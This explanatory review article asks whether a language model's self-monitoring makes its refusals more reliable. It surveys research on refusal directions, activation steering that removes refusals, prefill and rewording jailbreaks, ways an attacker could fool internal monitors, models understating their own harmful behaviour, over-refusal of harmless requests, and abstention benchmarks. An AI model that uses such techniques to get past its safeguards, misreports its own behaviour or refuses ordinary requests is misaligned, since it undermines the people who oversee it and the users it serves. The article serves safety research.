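# Does a model's ability to monitor its own states make its refusals more reliable?

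## What refusal and self-monitoring are, and how a link between them can be tested

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people's requests and to decline some of them. Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful. Self-monitoring means a model's use of information about its own states or outputs, such as whether it is likely to refuse or whether someone has tampered with its internal workings. Researchers have found such information in many models. Whether it makes refusals harder to bypass is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing several similar-sounding abilities.

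### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training for refusal typically has two stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's version. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate worked examples. The developers give a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy, record its reasoning and answer, discard the unsafe answers, and train on the rest with the policy text removed from the request. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's older scheme rewarded the model for refusing when it should. The newer one gives each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product $h \cdot s$. An unsafe answer then gets no reward, however useful it is, while a refusal that offers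 a good alternative can still get a high one.

In both stages, the model learns from examples which requests to refuse, without acquiring a rule that anyone could look up, and it can refuse too much or too little. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?"; refusing the second question is a false refusal. As an example of the opposite error, Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a hazardous technical question when it was worded neutrally, but refused when the wording hinted at bad intent, although both versions asked for the same facts.

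A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the simplest kind, a user who has been refused asks for the same thing as dialogue for a character in a play. No training method has fixed this weakness without drawbacks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models. None of them spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal correctable through small edits.

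Models also decline to answer because they do not or cannot know the answer, which is called abstention. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) say a model should abstain when asked who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, and should refuse when asked for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. Researchers do not use the two words consistently. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts every refusal to answer as abstention, including refusals of harmful requests, while other researchers call both behaviours refusal. A reader who misses this can easily mistake good results on unanswerable trivia for evidence that a model handles harmful requests well.

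### Looking inside a model, and interfering with it

A model processes text through a stack of layers, computing lists of numbers called activations. The residual stream is the running total that passes from one layer to the next, with each layer adding its contribution. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai and colleagues mainly used, has 36 layers. At each layer, its residual stream has 2,560 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

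A direction is a pattern in those numbers that tracks a concept. To find one for refusal, researchers collect a set $D^+$ of requests the model should refuse and a set $D^-$ of requests it should answer, record the activations $x(q)$ for each request $q$ at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{q \in D^+} x(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{q \in D^-} x(q), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

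Any other difference between the two sets also ends up in $r$. To limit this, Itai and colleagues built 64 pairs from shared templates ("Write a tutorial on how to …"), changing only the action and its object. Their directions changed the model's behaviour more than directions computed from unrelated collections of harmful and harmless prompts did.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + m\,\hat r$, where $m$ sets the strength. The standard demonstration is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). When the refusal direction was added, a model asked for three health benefits of yoga declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Across 13 open models, adding the direction produced refusals of harmless requests, and erasing it stopped refusals of harmful ones. Later work has questioned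 whether a single direction is enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for different kinds of non-compliance. It treats steering as a test of whether a direction is relevant, not as proof that the model normally uses that direction when it refuses.

Directions can also be used to measure how much of their mechanism refusal and abstention share. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, each containing a harmful prompt, an unanswerable prompt, and an answerable counterpart to each. At the layer where the refusal and abstention directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A classifier trained on the harmful prompts detected the unanswerable ones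 with about 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on the unanswerable prompts detected the harmful ones with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. So although the two directions overlap substantially, a model's internal signal that it doesn't know an answer seems to be a poor guide to whether a request is harmful.

The other common way to interfere is with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's own turn as if the model had written it. This requires no access to activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used questions on which a model had a stable preference. If the model reliably chose indie games over blockbusters, for example, they wrote the opening of an answer praising blockbusters and let the model continue. Detection means correctly reporting an alteration, in this case that the model didn't write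 the opening. Resistance means behaving as the unaltered model would, in this case by still settling on indie games.

### A chain of four links

For self-monitoring to make refusal more reliable, the model must have an internal signal that it can report, its behaviour must depend on that signal, and this dependence must hold when someone tries to break the model's refusals. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a burglar explains, in usable detail, how to defeat a particular house alarm.

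- A researcher reading the activations finds the harmfulness signal high. Asked whether the request is harmful, the model answers that it is only fiction. The signal exists and the report fails.
- A second model, asked the same question, answers that the request is harmful. When nobody asks, it writes the story, alarm instructions and all. The report is fine and the behaviour ignores it.
- A third model refuses, and it refuses because of the signal: when the researcher erases the signal, the refusals stop. The user then rewords the request until the signal no longer rises, and the model complies. Behaviour depends on the signal, but the dependence does not survive the attack.

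*CT0: Cybersecurity Transformer* (2026) reports a real example of the first break. A fast classification head on the model recognised refusals among 600 of the model's responses with 96.5% accuracy, but the model itself missed 48.9% of its refusals when prompted to judge the response it had just produced.

A model's behaviour can depend on a signal that the model never reports, so a failed report does not rule out useful self-monitoring. Reports matter mostly because users and developers can ask for them.

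An accurate report also doesn't show how the model got the information. A model has privileged access when it knows something about its own states that an outside observer with the same text doesn't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an everyday example: people can tell that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe, by contrast, a man who wakes up, reads the thermometer that someone used on him while he slept, and correctly announces that he has a fever. Anyone else in the room could have learned this from the same thermometer.

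In one test of self-monitoring, models had to report their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and models that had written a "factual" one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a more favourable result, in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The textbook calls the overall evidence mixed.

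A model can refuse without privileged access to its own states. A model that rereads its half-written answer, detects that it is harmful and stops has monitored itself usefully. But a separate filter reading the same words could do the same job, and may be harder for an attacker to manipulate.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

The easiest test is to measure self-monitoring and robustness across many models or prompts and check whether they rise together. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between detecting a prefill and resisting it (r = 0.08). A strong correlation would also have been weak evidence about whether self-monitoring improves robustness, since a larger or better-trained model may be better at both. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that in people, the correlation between confidence and accuracy shifts with how confident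 a person generally sounds, even if their insight stays the same.

Dissociation means finding one ability without the other. A single clear case of detection without resistance proves that detection is not enough for resistance, but detection could still help.

Only intervention, which means changing one ability and measuring the other, directly tests whether one affects the other. It works if the change affects only the targeted ability. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect steering and found that they became easier to steer. But in the model they tested on harmful requests, the training also weakened refusal when no steering was present. The result is good evidence that detection can improve without refusal improving, but weaker evidence about cause, because it doesn't show what better detection would do in a model whose refusals were otherwise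 intact.

### Measuring detection and confidence

Suppose a model must predict whether it will refuse a request, and a researcher then submits the request in a fresh conversation. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorts the outcomes in the usual way. A hit is a predicted refusal that happens, and a miss is a refusal the model failed to predict. A false alarm is a predicted refusal that never comes, and a correct rejection is correctly predicted compliance. The same four boxes serve for detecting an alteration, where the false positive rate is the share of unaltered cases that the model flags:

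$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. The criterion $c$ measures its lean towards one answer:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$. A detector with 90% hits and 20% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 2.1, as does one with 60% hits and 3% false alarms. They separate the cases equally well, but the first flags far more readily ($c \approx -0.2$ against $+0.8$). If the false alarm rate is exactly zero, the formula has no finite value. The usual fix is to add half a case to the zero count, as the perception study *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination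 from reality* does.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather: of the days on which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should be wet. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

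$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15. Predictions with a low ECE can still be uninformative. If a model refuses 90% of a set of requests and predicts refusal with 90% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its predictions don't distinguish the requests it will refuse from those it will answer.

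A detection rate without a false positive rate is even less informative, since a model that always reports tampering detects all of it. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Steering pushed the model towards "Yes", but it did so by the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment (r = 0.999 across 40 settings), so the "Yes" answers were not evidence of detection. This may not be true in every experiment. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steered models agreed with an absurd question at most 12 to 16% of the time, compared with detection rates of 30 to 60%.

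The choice of control cases also matters. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added prompts that pushed a model towards a concept through text alone. Four open models often reported these as interference with their activations, an error that ordinary control prompts would not have exposed.

False alarms do more harm once a model acts on them. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves manipulation, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 of the flagged conversations involve manipulation, so if the model refuses whenever it flags one, nearly all the people it refuses weren't trying to manipulate it.

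### Why there might be a link, and why there might not

Self-monitoring might make refusals more reliable because a model that notices it is being manipulated, or that its answer has turned harmful, could stop. Hahami and colleagues express the hope that a model could flag internal problems before any harmful output appears. Such a monitor would be present wherever the model is used, and might detect problems that no text filter could.

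However, the monitor and the behaviour it watches run on the same activations, so an attack that distorts one may distort the other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a harmless example. Lindsey prefilled a Claude model's answer with the out-of-place word "bread", and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was therefore checking the word against its earlier activations, and anyone who could alter those activations could defeat the check.

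Most attackers can control only the prompt, but that may be enough to suppress a model's internal signal of harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) track harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in the model's activations. They found that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact, while others suppress it before the model begins its response. A monitor that relied on the signal at that point would catch the first kind of jailbreak but miss the second.

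## Predicting one's own refusals

Gondil tested how well four models predict their own refusals: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. All four did far better than chance. However, someone who only read the requests might have done about as well. None of the requests was a jailbreak.

### The experiment

Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests on ten topics, including weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech and fraud. Each topic had five clearly safe requests, five edgy but benign, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 prompts per model (somewhat more for Llama).

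In the first conversation, the model saw the request and had to predict whether it would refuse, then rate its confidence and the request's harmfulness from 1 to 5. In the second, which carried over nothing from the first, it received only the request. An automated classifier sorted each answer into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil counted both kinds of refusal as refusing.

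| Model | Correct predictions | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 |

A negative criterion means the model leans towards predicting refusal. Accuracy also varied by topic. The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech (98.9 to 100%) and weaker on weapons, while GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech (82.2%).

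The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy shifted by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, and GPT-5.2 dropped to 56.8%. Llama's accuracy hardly changed, because it tends either to refuse outright or to answer. The other models often decline one part of a request and help with the rest, so whether a prediction of "I will refuse" is correct can depend on the definition.

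### From sensitivity to accuracy

The formulas for d′ and c can be turned round to recover the two rates behind them:

$$z(\text{hit rate}) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(\text{false alarm rate}) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

For Sonnet 4, this gives $z(\text{hit rate}) = 1.755 + 0.42 = 2.175$, a hit rate of about 98.5%, and $z(\text{false alarm rate}) = -1.755 + 0.42 = -1.335$, a false alarm rate of about 9%. Sonnet 4 predicted nearly all of its refusals, but also predicted refusal for about one in eleven of the requests it then answered. The raw counts, 3 misses and 60 false alarms, are consistent with these rates.

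Together, the rates and counts imply that Sonnet 4 refused about 235 of the 900 prompts. A model that always predicted "I will comply" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time. The baseline for the 93% figure is this 74%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Llama distinguished requests it would refuse from requests it would answer about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, yet one in five of its predictions was wrong. Its d′ and criterion imply that it correctly predicted 99.4% of its refusals (hits) but also predicted refusal for 21.6% of the requests it answered (false alarms). Since most requests get an answer, those false alarms lowered its accuracy considerably. With the same d′ and no bias toward either prediction, Llama would have had 95% hits and 5% false alarms, for an accuracy of about 95%.

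The published figures for Llama are not quite consistent. On requests it consistently answered, its predictions were only 68.7% accurate, which implies a false alarm rate of about 31%, not 21.6%. With either rate, Llama clearly leans strongly towards predicting refusal, but its exact d′ is doubtful.

### Requests near the boundary

Gondil also grouped the requests by how often the model actually refused them across the different wordings. Sensitivity was 1.5 to 2.8 for requests that a model nearly always answered or nearly always refused, and 0.5 to 2.1 for those in between. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on requests that "leaned safe".

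This comparison is weaker than it looks. Each request had three wordings, so the lowest possible refusal rate above zero is one in three, and a request with a rate below 20% is one the model never refused. There are then no refusals to predict, and the hit rate is undefined. Gondil's correction for extreme rates adds half a case to the hits and one to the total, which turns zero out of zero into 50%, and $z(0.5) = 0$. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate on these requests was 3.6%, and $z(0.036) \approx -1.8$. The false alarm rate alone therefore gives a d′ of about 1.8, the published value.

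Accuracy is a better guide here. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted its response to 96.4% of the prompts in the safe group, but only 66.0% of those in the group it refused about one time in three. Always predicting compliance would have been about two-thirds accurate in that second group, so GPT-5.2 showed no useful knowledge of which wording would make it refuse. Sonnet 4.5 did better, with about 78% accuracy on both sides of the boundary. Predictions that ignored the wording could have been at most 67% accurate, so Sonnet 4.5 seems to have anticipated some of the effect of rewording, although this rests on only about a hundred predictions.

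These models were least able to predict their behaviour when it depended on wording. This is the most important part of the result for jailbreaks, because many attacks work by rewording a request until the model stops refusing it.

### Could anyone have made these predictions?

People can often predict a model's refusals from the requests alone. Someone who has never used Sonnet 4 could guess that it will explain how vaccines work and won't help build a bomb. A test of privileged access would therefore need a second model to predict the first one's refusals from the same text, and Gondil did not include this comparison.

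Gondil's published numbers allow a rough comparison between Sonnet 4's predictions of its own refusals and a rule based only on the harm level Gondil assigned to each prompt. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones. These appear to be Sonnet 4's rates because, together with refusals of nearly all the clearly harmful requests, they add up to its total of about 235 refusals. A rule that predicted refusal for the top two harm levels and compliance for the rest would be wrong on about 65 of the 900 prompts. Its accuracy would be about 93%, the same as Sonnet 4's.

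Sonnet 4 made different mistakes from this rule. On likely harmful requests, it was wrong 20.7% of the time, while the rule would be wrong 43% of the time. On borderline requests, it was wrong 9.0% of the time, while the rule would almost never be wrong. So Sonnet 4 could partly predict which likely harmful requests it would answer. That ability might come from self-knowledge or from details in the text that a five-level label leaves out.

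Some evidence suggests that the models were judging how harmful a request was and assuming they would refuse harmful ones. The model's own harm rating was the best predictor of an error (r = 0.27), and nearly all of Sonnet 4's errors were predicted refusals that did not happen. The question makes this approach more likely because it asks for the harm rating and the prediction together.

### Adding a second model

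In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, though mostly on behaviour much simpler than refusal. They fine-tuned one model, meaning they trained it further on a narrow set of examples, to answer questions about its own hypothetical outputs, such as what the second character of its answer would be or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model and tested both on new kinds of prompt. If everything useful was in the training examples, the first model should have had no advantage.

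Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

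After the self-prediction training, Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from a Claude model, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

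"Looking Inward" suggests that a model predicts its own behaviour by internally simulating the start of its answer and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why self-prediction failed for long outputs: the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or even the length of a response. Refusals might be easier to simulate, because they are often recognisable from the first few words. But the advantage of self-prediction disappeared in the closest behaviour tested, which was whether a model abandons its answer when a user pushes back. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

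Before self-prediction training, the models in *Looking Inward* did little better than guessing the most common answer. Gondil's models had no such training, so *Looking Inward* is weak evidence that they also introspected.

### What later tests found

A model might predict itself better than another model does only because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, then asked it which sentence was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. This weakens the case for privileged access in models that haven't been trained to predict themselves,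 but it doesn't refute the finding about models that have, since the study included no such training.

Other researchers accept that the advantage exists but dispute what it means. Lindsey takes it as a sign that models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but not that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. Singh and colleagues argue similarly that simulating an answer uses the same mechanisms as giving it and needs no separate process that monitors the model's states. For refusals, this dispute matters less than whether the predictions are accurate and whether they could be obtained another way.

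The more recent results on that question are mostly discouraging. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, and subtracted the score of a dummy predictor based only on how the model usually behaves. On a scale where 0 is no better than the dummy and 1 is the maximum, the best model scored 0.147. Training improved the scores of three open models, but afterwards a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. In a different pairing, the models predicted themselves best on one type of question.

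Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or misusing a tool. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated only weakly with its behaviour (r = 0.24). The correlation was just as strong when the same model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and stronger for the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Being asked about themselves also made the models understate harmful behaviour. In forecasting, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) likewise found that models were at most marginally better at anticipating what their own forecasts would depend on than what another model's would.

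These last two results do not transfer directly to Gondil's test, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that a model may be able to read off its response to one specific prompt, since it computes that response while processing the prompt, whereas no single computation contains a general tendency. Predicting whether it will refuse one request is the easier task, but Gondil's data don't show whether a model predicts its own refusals better than similar models could predict them.

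### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Predictions could be useful even if they involve no privileged access. Gondil proposes that a system should trust a model's most confident predictions and pass the others to a human reviewer. For Sonnet 4.5, 85.4% of predictions had a confidence of 5, and 98.3% of those were right.

The benefit depends on whether the errors are among the model's low-confidence predictions. The table below converts Gondil's accuracy and coverage figures into approximate counts per 1,000 predictions.

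| Model | Sent to a reviewer | Wrong predictions sent | Wrong predictions not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 348 | 47 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146 | 28 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 130 | 22 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 209 | 13 | 187 |

With Sonnet 4.5, a reviewer who read 15% of the cases would find about two thirds of the errors. With GPT-5.2, reading a similar share would find only a fifth, because 80% of its errors had a confidence of 5. Llama was right about 76% of the time when most confident and about 94% of the time otherwise, so a reviewer would find more of its errors by picking cases at random than by reading the less confident ones.

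Recalibration, or adjusting stated confidence to match past accuracy, would make GPT-5.2's confidence scores more accurate but would not help much with routing. If nearly all the predictions carry a confidence of 5, reinterpreting a 5 as 90% instead of 98% doesn't help the reviewer identify the wrong ones.

Even for Sonnet 4.5, an "error" in this scheme is a wrong prediction, not a wrong decision. If the model confidently predicts that it will answer a dangerous request and then does, the prediction is correct and no reviewer sees the case. Routing picks out requests where the model's behaviour is hard to predict. These are worth reviewing, since a model that refuses one wording and answers another is probably wrong on one of them, but they are not the same as the requests that do harm.

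### Predictions under attack

No 2026 study appears to have had models predict whether they would refuse particular jailbreaks and then tested them on those jailbreaks, though the experiment would be simple. A jailbreak that made a request look innocent might also mislead the model when it predicts its response, in which case it would confidently expect to comply. Or the model might predict refusal and then comply. A developer could treat that mismatch as a warning of an attack, but the warning would not be very precise, because Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times with no attack.

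The closest evidence concerns the general rules that models state. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of request, including whether a request's phrasing matters. It then tested them on 450 requests and 9,000 rewordings of those requests, which included misspellings, dialect and translations. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B stated a policy of refusing without exception in more than 70% of the categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 66% of the original requests but 14% of the rewordings, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 56% and 19%. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% to 23%, and the rate for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 94% to 75%.

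The true gap between rule and behaviour may be smaller than this. A keyword search for refusal phrases classified most responses, and Mittal's example phrases are all in English, so some refusals in other languages may have counted as compliance. Some of the rules were also ones nobody would want a model to follow. DeepSeek's stated rule, for example, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but it then wrote a friendly Facebook post promoting Hinduism. At least some of o4-mini's refusals came from Microsoft Azure's content filter, which blocked the request before it reached the model. The drop under rewording is still large for every model, and models' statements that phrasing doesn't affect them are often wrong.

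Zeng and colleagues also give an example in which a model had to predict its behavior on a single prompt, a more specific task than stating a rule for a whole category, and it did no better. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 a question about substances that bodybuilders abuse, with three possible additions, and asked which was most likely to change whether it refused. Opus chose an instruction to assume the worst about the user. That instruction produced no refusals in five trials, while a demand for a particular output format produced one in five. A single refusal is weak evidence that the format matters, but Opus clearly overestimated the effect of the instruction.

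A model's predictions can also fail after someone changes the model. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), retrained versions of a Qwen model that complied with harmful requests reported being no more likely to do so than a typical assistant.

Better self-prediction would not necessarily favour the defender. Zeng and colleagues point out that if a model can accurately explain why it refused a harmful request, the explanation helps an auditor understand the refusal but also helps an attacker design a jailbreak around it.

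## Declining questions the model cannot answer

Self-monitoring ought to matter more for declining questions a model can't answer than for refusing harmful requests. A separate filter can judge a request for bomb-building instructions from its text, because the instructions are dangerous whichever model receives the request. But models differ in whether they know who directed an obscure film, so the text of that question is only weak evidence of whether a particular model can answer it.

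Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The researchers also had models estimate the probability that their own answers were true, and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Both estimates were informative, though the trained predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

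Multiple choice is an easy setting because the model only has to weigh the options it is given. On open factual questions, the result depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied three methods to the open model Qwen3-32B and got different results. Only one method, asking each question many times and counting how often the model abstained, revealed that the model was overconfident.

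### Current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, and totals are scaled from −100 to 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version is harder because it leaves out the questions that most models could answer.

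The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{abstained}}$$

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of answering when it should have abstained, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. This rate doesn't measure how often a model abstains when it would have been right, so a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. Despite its low rate, Argon is not among the three models with the highest net scores.

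Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, but it rarely abstains. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it in September on the benchmark's earlier version, it attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Frontier models can correctly answer many more questions than they could a year ago, but some still guess on most of the questions they can't answer.

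### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should guess depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. If the penalty for a wrong answer is $k$, the threshold is $k/(1+k)$. The Omniscience benchmark has a penalty of 1, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

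Following this rule requires calibration. A model that is 80% confident should gain an average of 0.2 points by answering. But if it is right only 60% of the time at that confidence, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer and would score higher by abstaining.

Recalibration would correct this error, but it wouldn't help a model distinguish the questions it knows from the ones it doesn't. Suppose two models would each get the same 60 of 100 questions right. The first is 60% confident about every question, while the second is 100% confident about the 60 it knows and 0% confident about the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated. Under the 3-point penalty, the first model should abstain on every question and score 0, while the second can answer the 60 it knows and score 60.

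The penalty can also change which model scores higher. In the September figures, about 24% of Fable 5.1's responses and about 22% of Fable 5's were wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the two models tie at about 43 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1, the more knowledgeable model, scores about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, and both would score higher by abstaining on every question.

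### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues designed a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how often a model abstains. They call it the Refusal Index, although it concerns abstention. For each question $i$, let $r_i$ be the probability that the model abstains and $w_i$ the probability that it would be wrong. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

$$\text{RI} = \text{Corr}\bigl(\text{Rank}(r_i),\ \text{Rank}(w_i)\bigr)$$

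A model scores 1 if it is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

Estimating these probabilities directly would mean asking every question many times. Pan and colleagues instead run the test twice. The first time, the model may abstain. The second time, it has to answer the questions it declined. Each question then has two labels: whether the model abstained, and whether its answer was right. The researchers assume that a continuous tendency lies behind each label and that, after rescaling, the two tendencies follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation $\rho$. They choose the $\rho$ that best fits the four observed counts and convert it:

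$$\text{RI} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. Abstaining at random would cover about 25 of the questions it would get wrong. If the model's abstentions cover 35 of them, the overlap is 0.35 of all questions. In this evenly split case, the overlap equals $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$, which gives $\rho \approx 0.59$ and an index of about 0.57.

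Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. They also compared different kinds of question for five open models, which were worst at abstaining when the material in the prompt could not settle the question. The average index was 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, but 0.32 when the prompt contained a passage without the answer and 0.24 when it contained contradictory information. In the 100-question example, an index of 0.48 would mean that about 33 of the 50 abstentions fell on questions the model would get wrong, and 0.24 would mean about 29, not much better than the 25 expected by chance.

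Accuracy predicted the index poorly (R² = 0.242). The index measures whether a model abstains in the right places, and a model that knows little can still do that well. Claude models had the highest scores. Most of the Qwen models also did better than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's size or knowledge. That is plausible, but 16 models are too few to measure the relationship with accuracy precisely. An R² of 0.242 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.8.

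Prompting a model to be careful mostly changes how readily it abstains and does little for its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. Pan and colleagues gave five models four system prompts that encouraged more or less caution. With the more cautious prompts, the models abstained more often and got a larger share of their remaining answers right, but they gave fewer right answers in total. In four of the models, the discrimination index changed by 6 to 19% of its average between the most and least cautious prompts, in no consistent direction. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, it changed by 42%.

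### Features that make a model abstain

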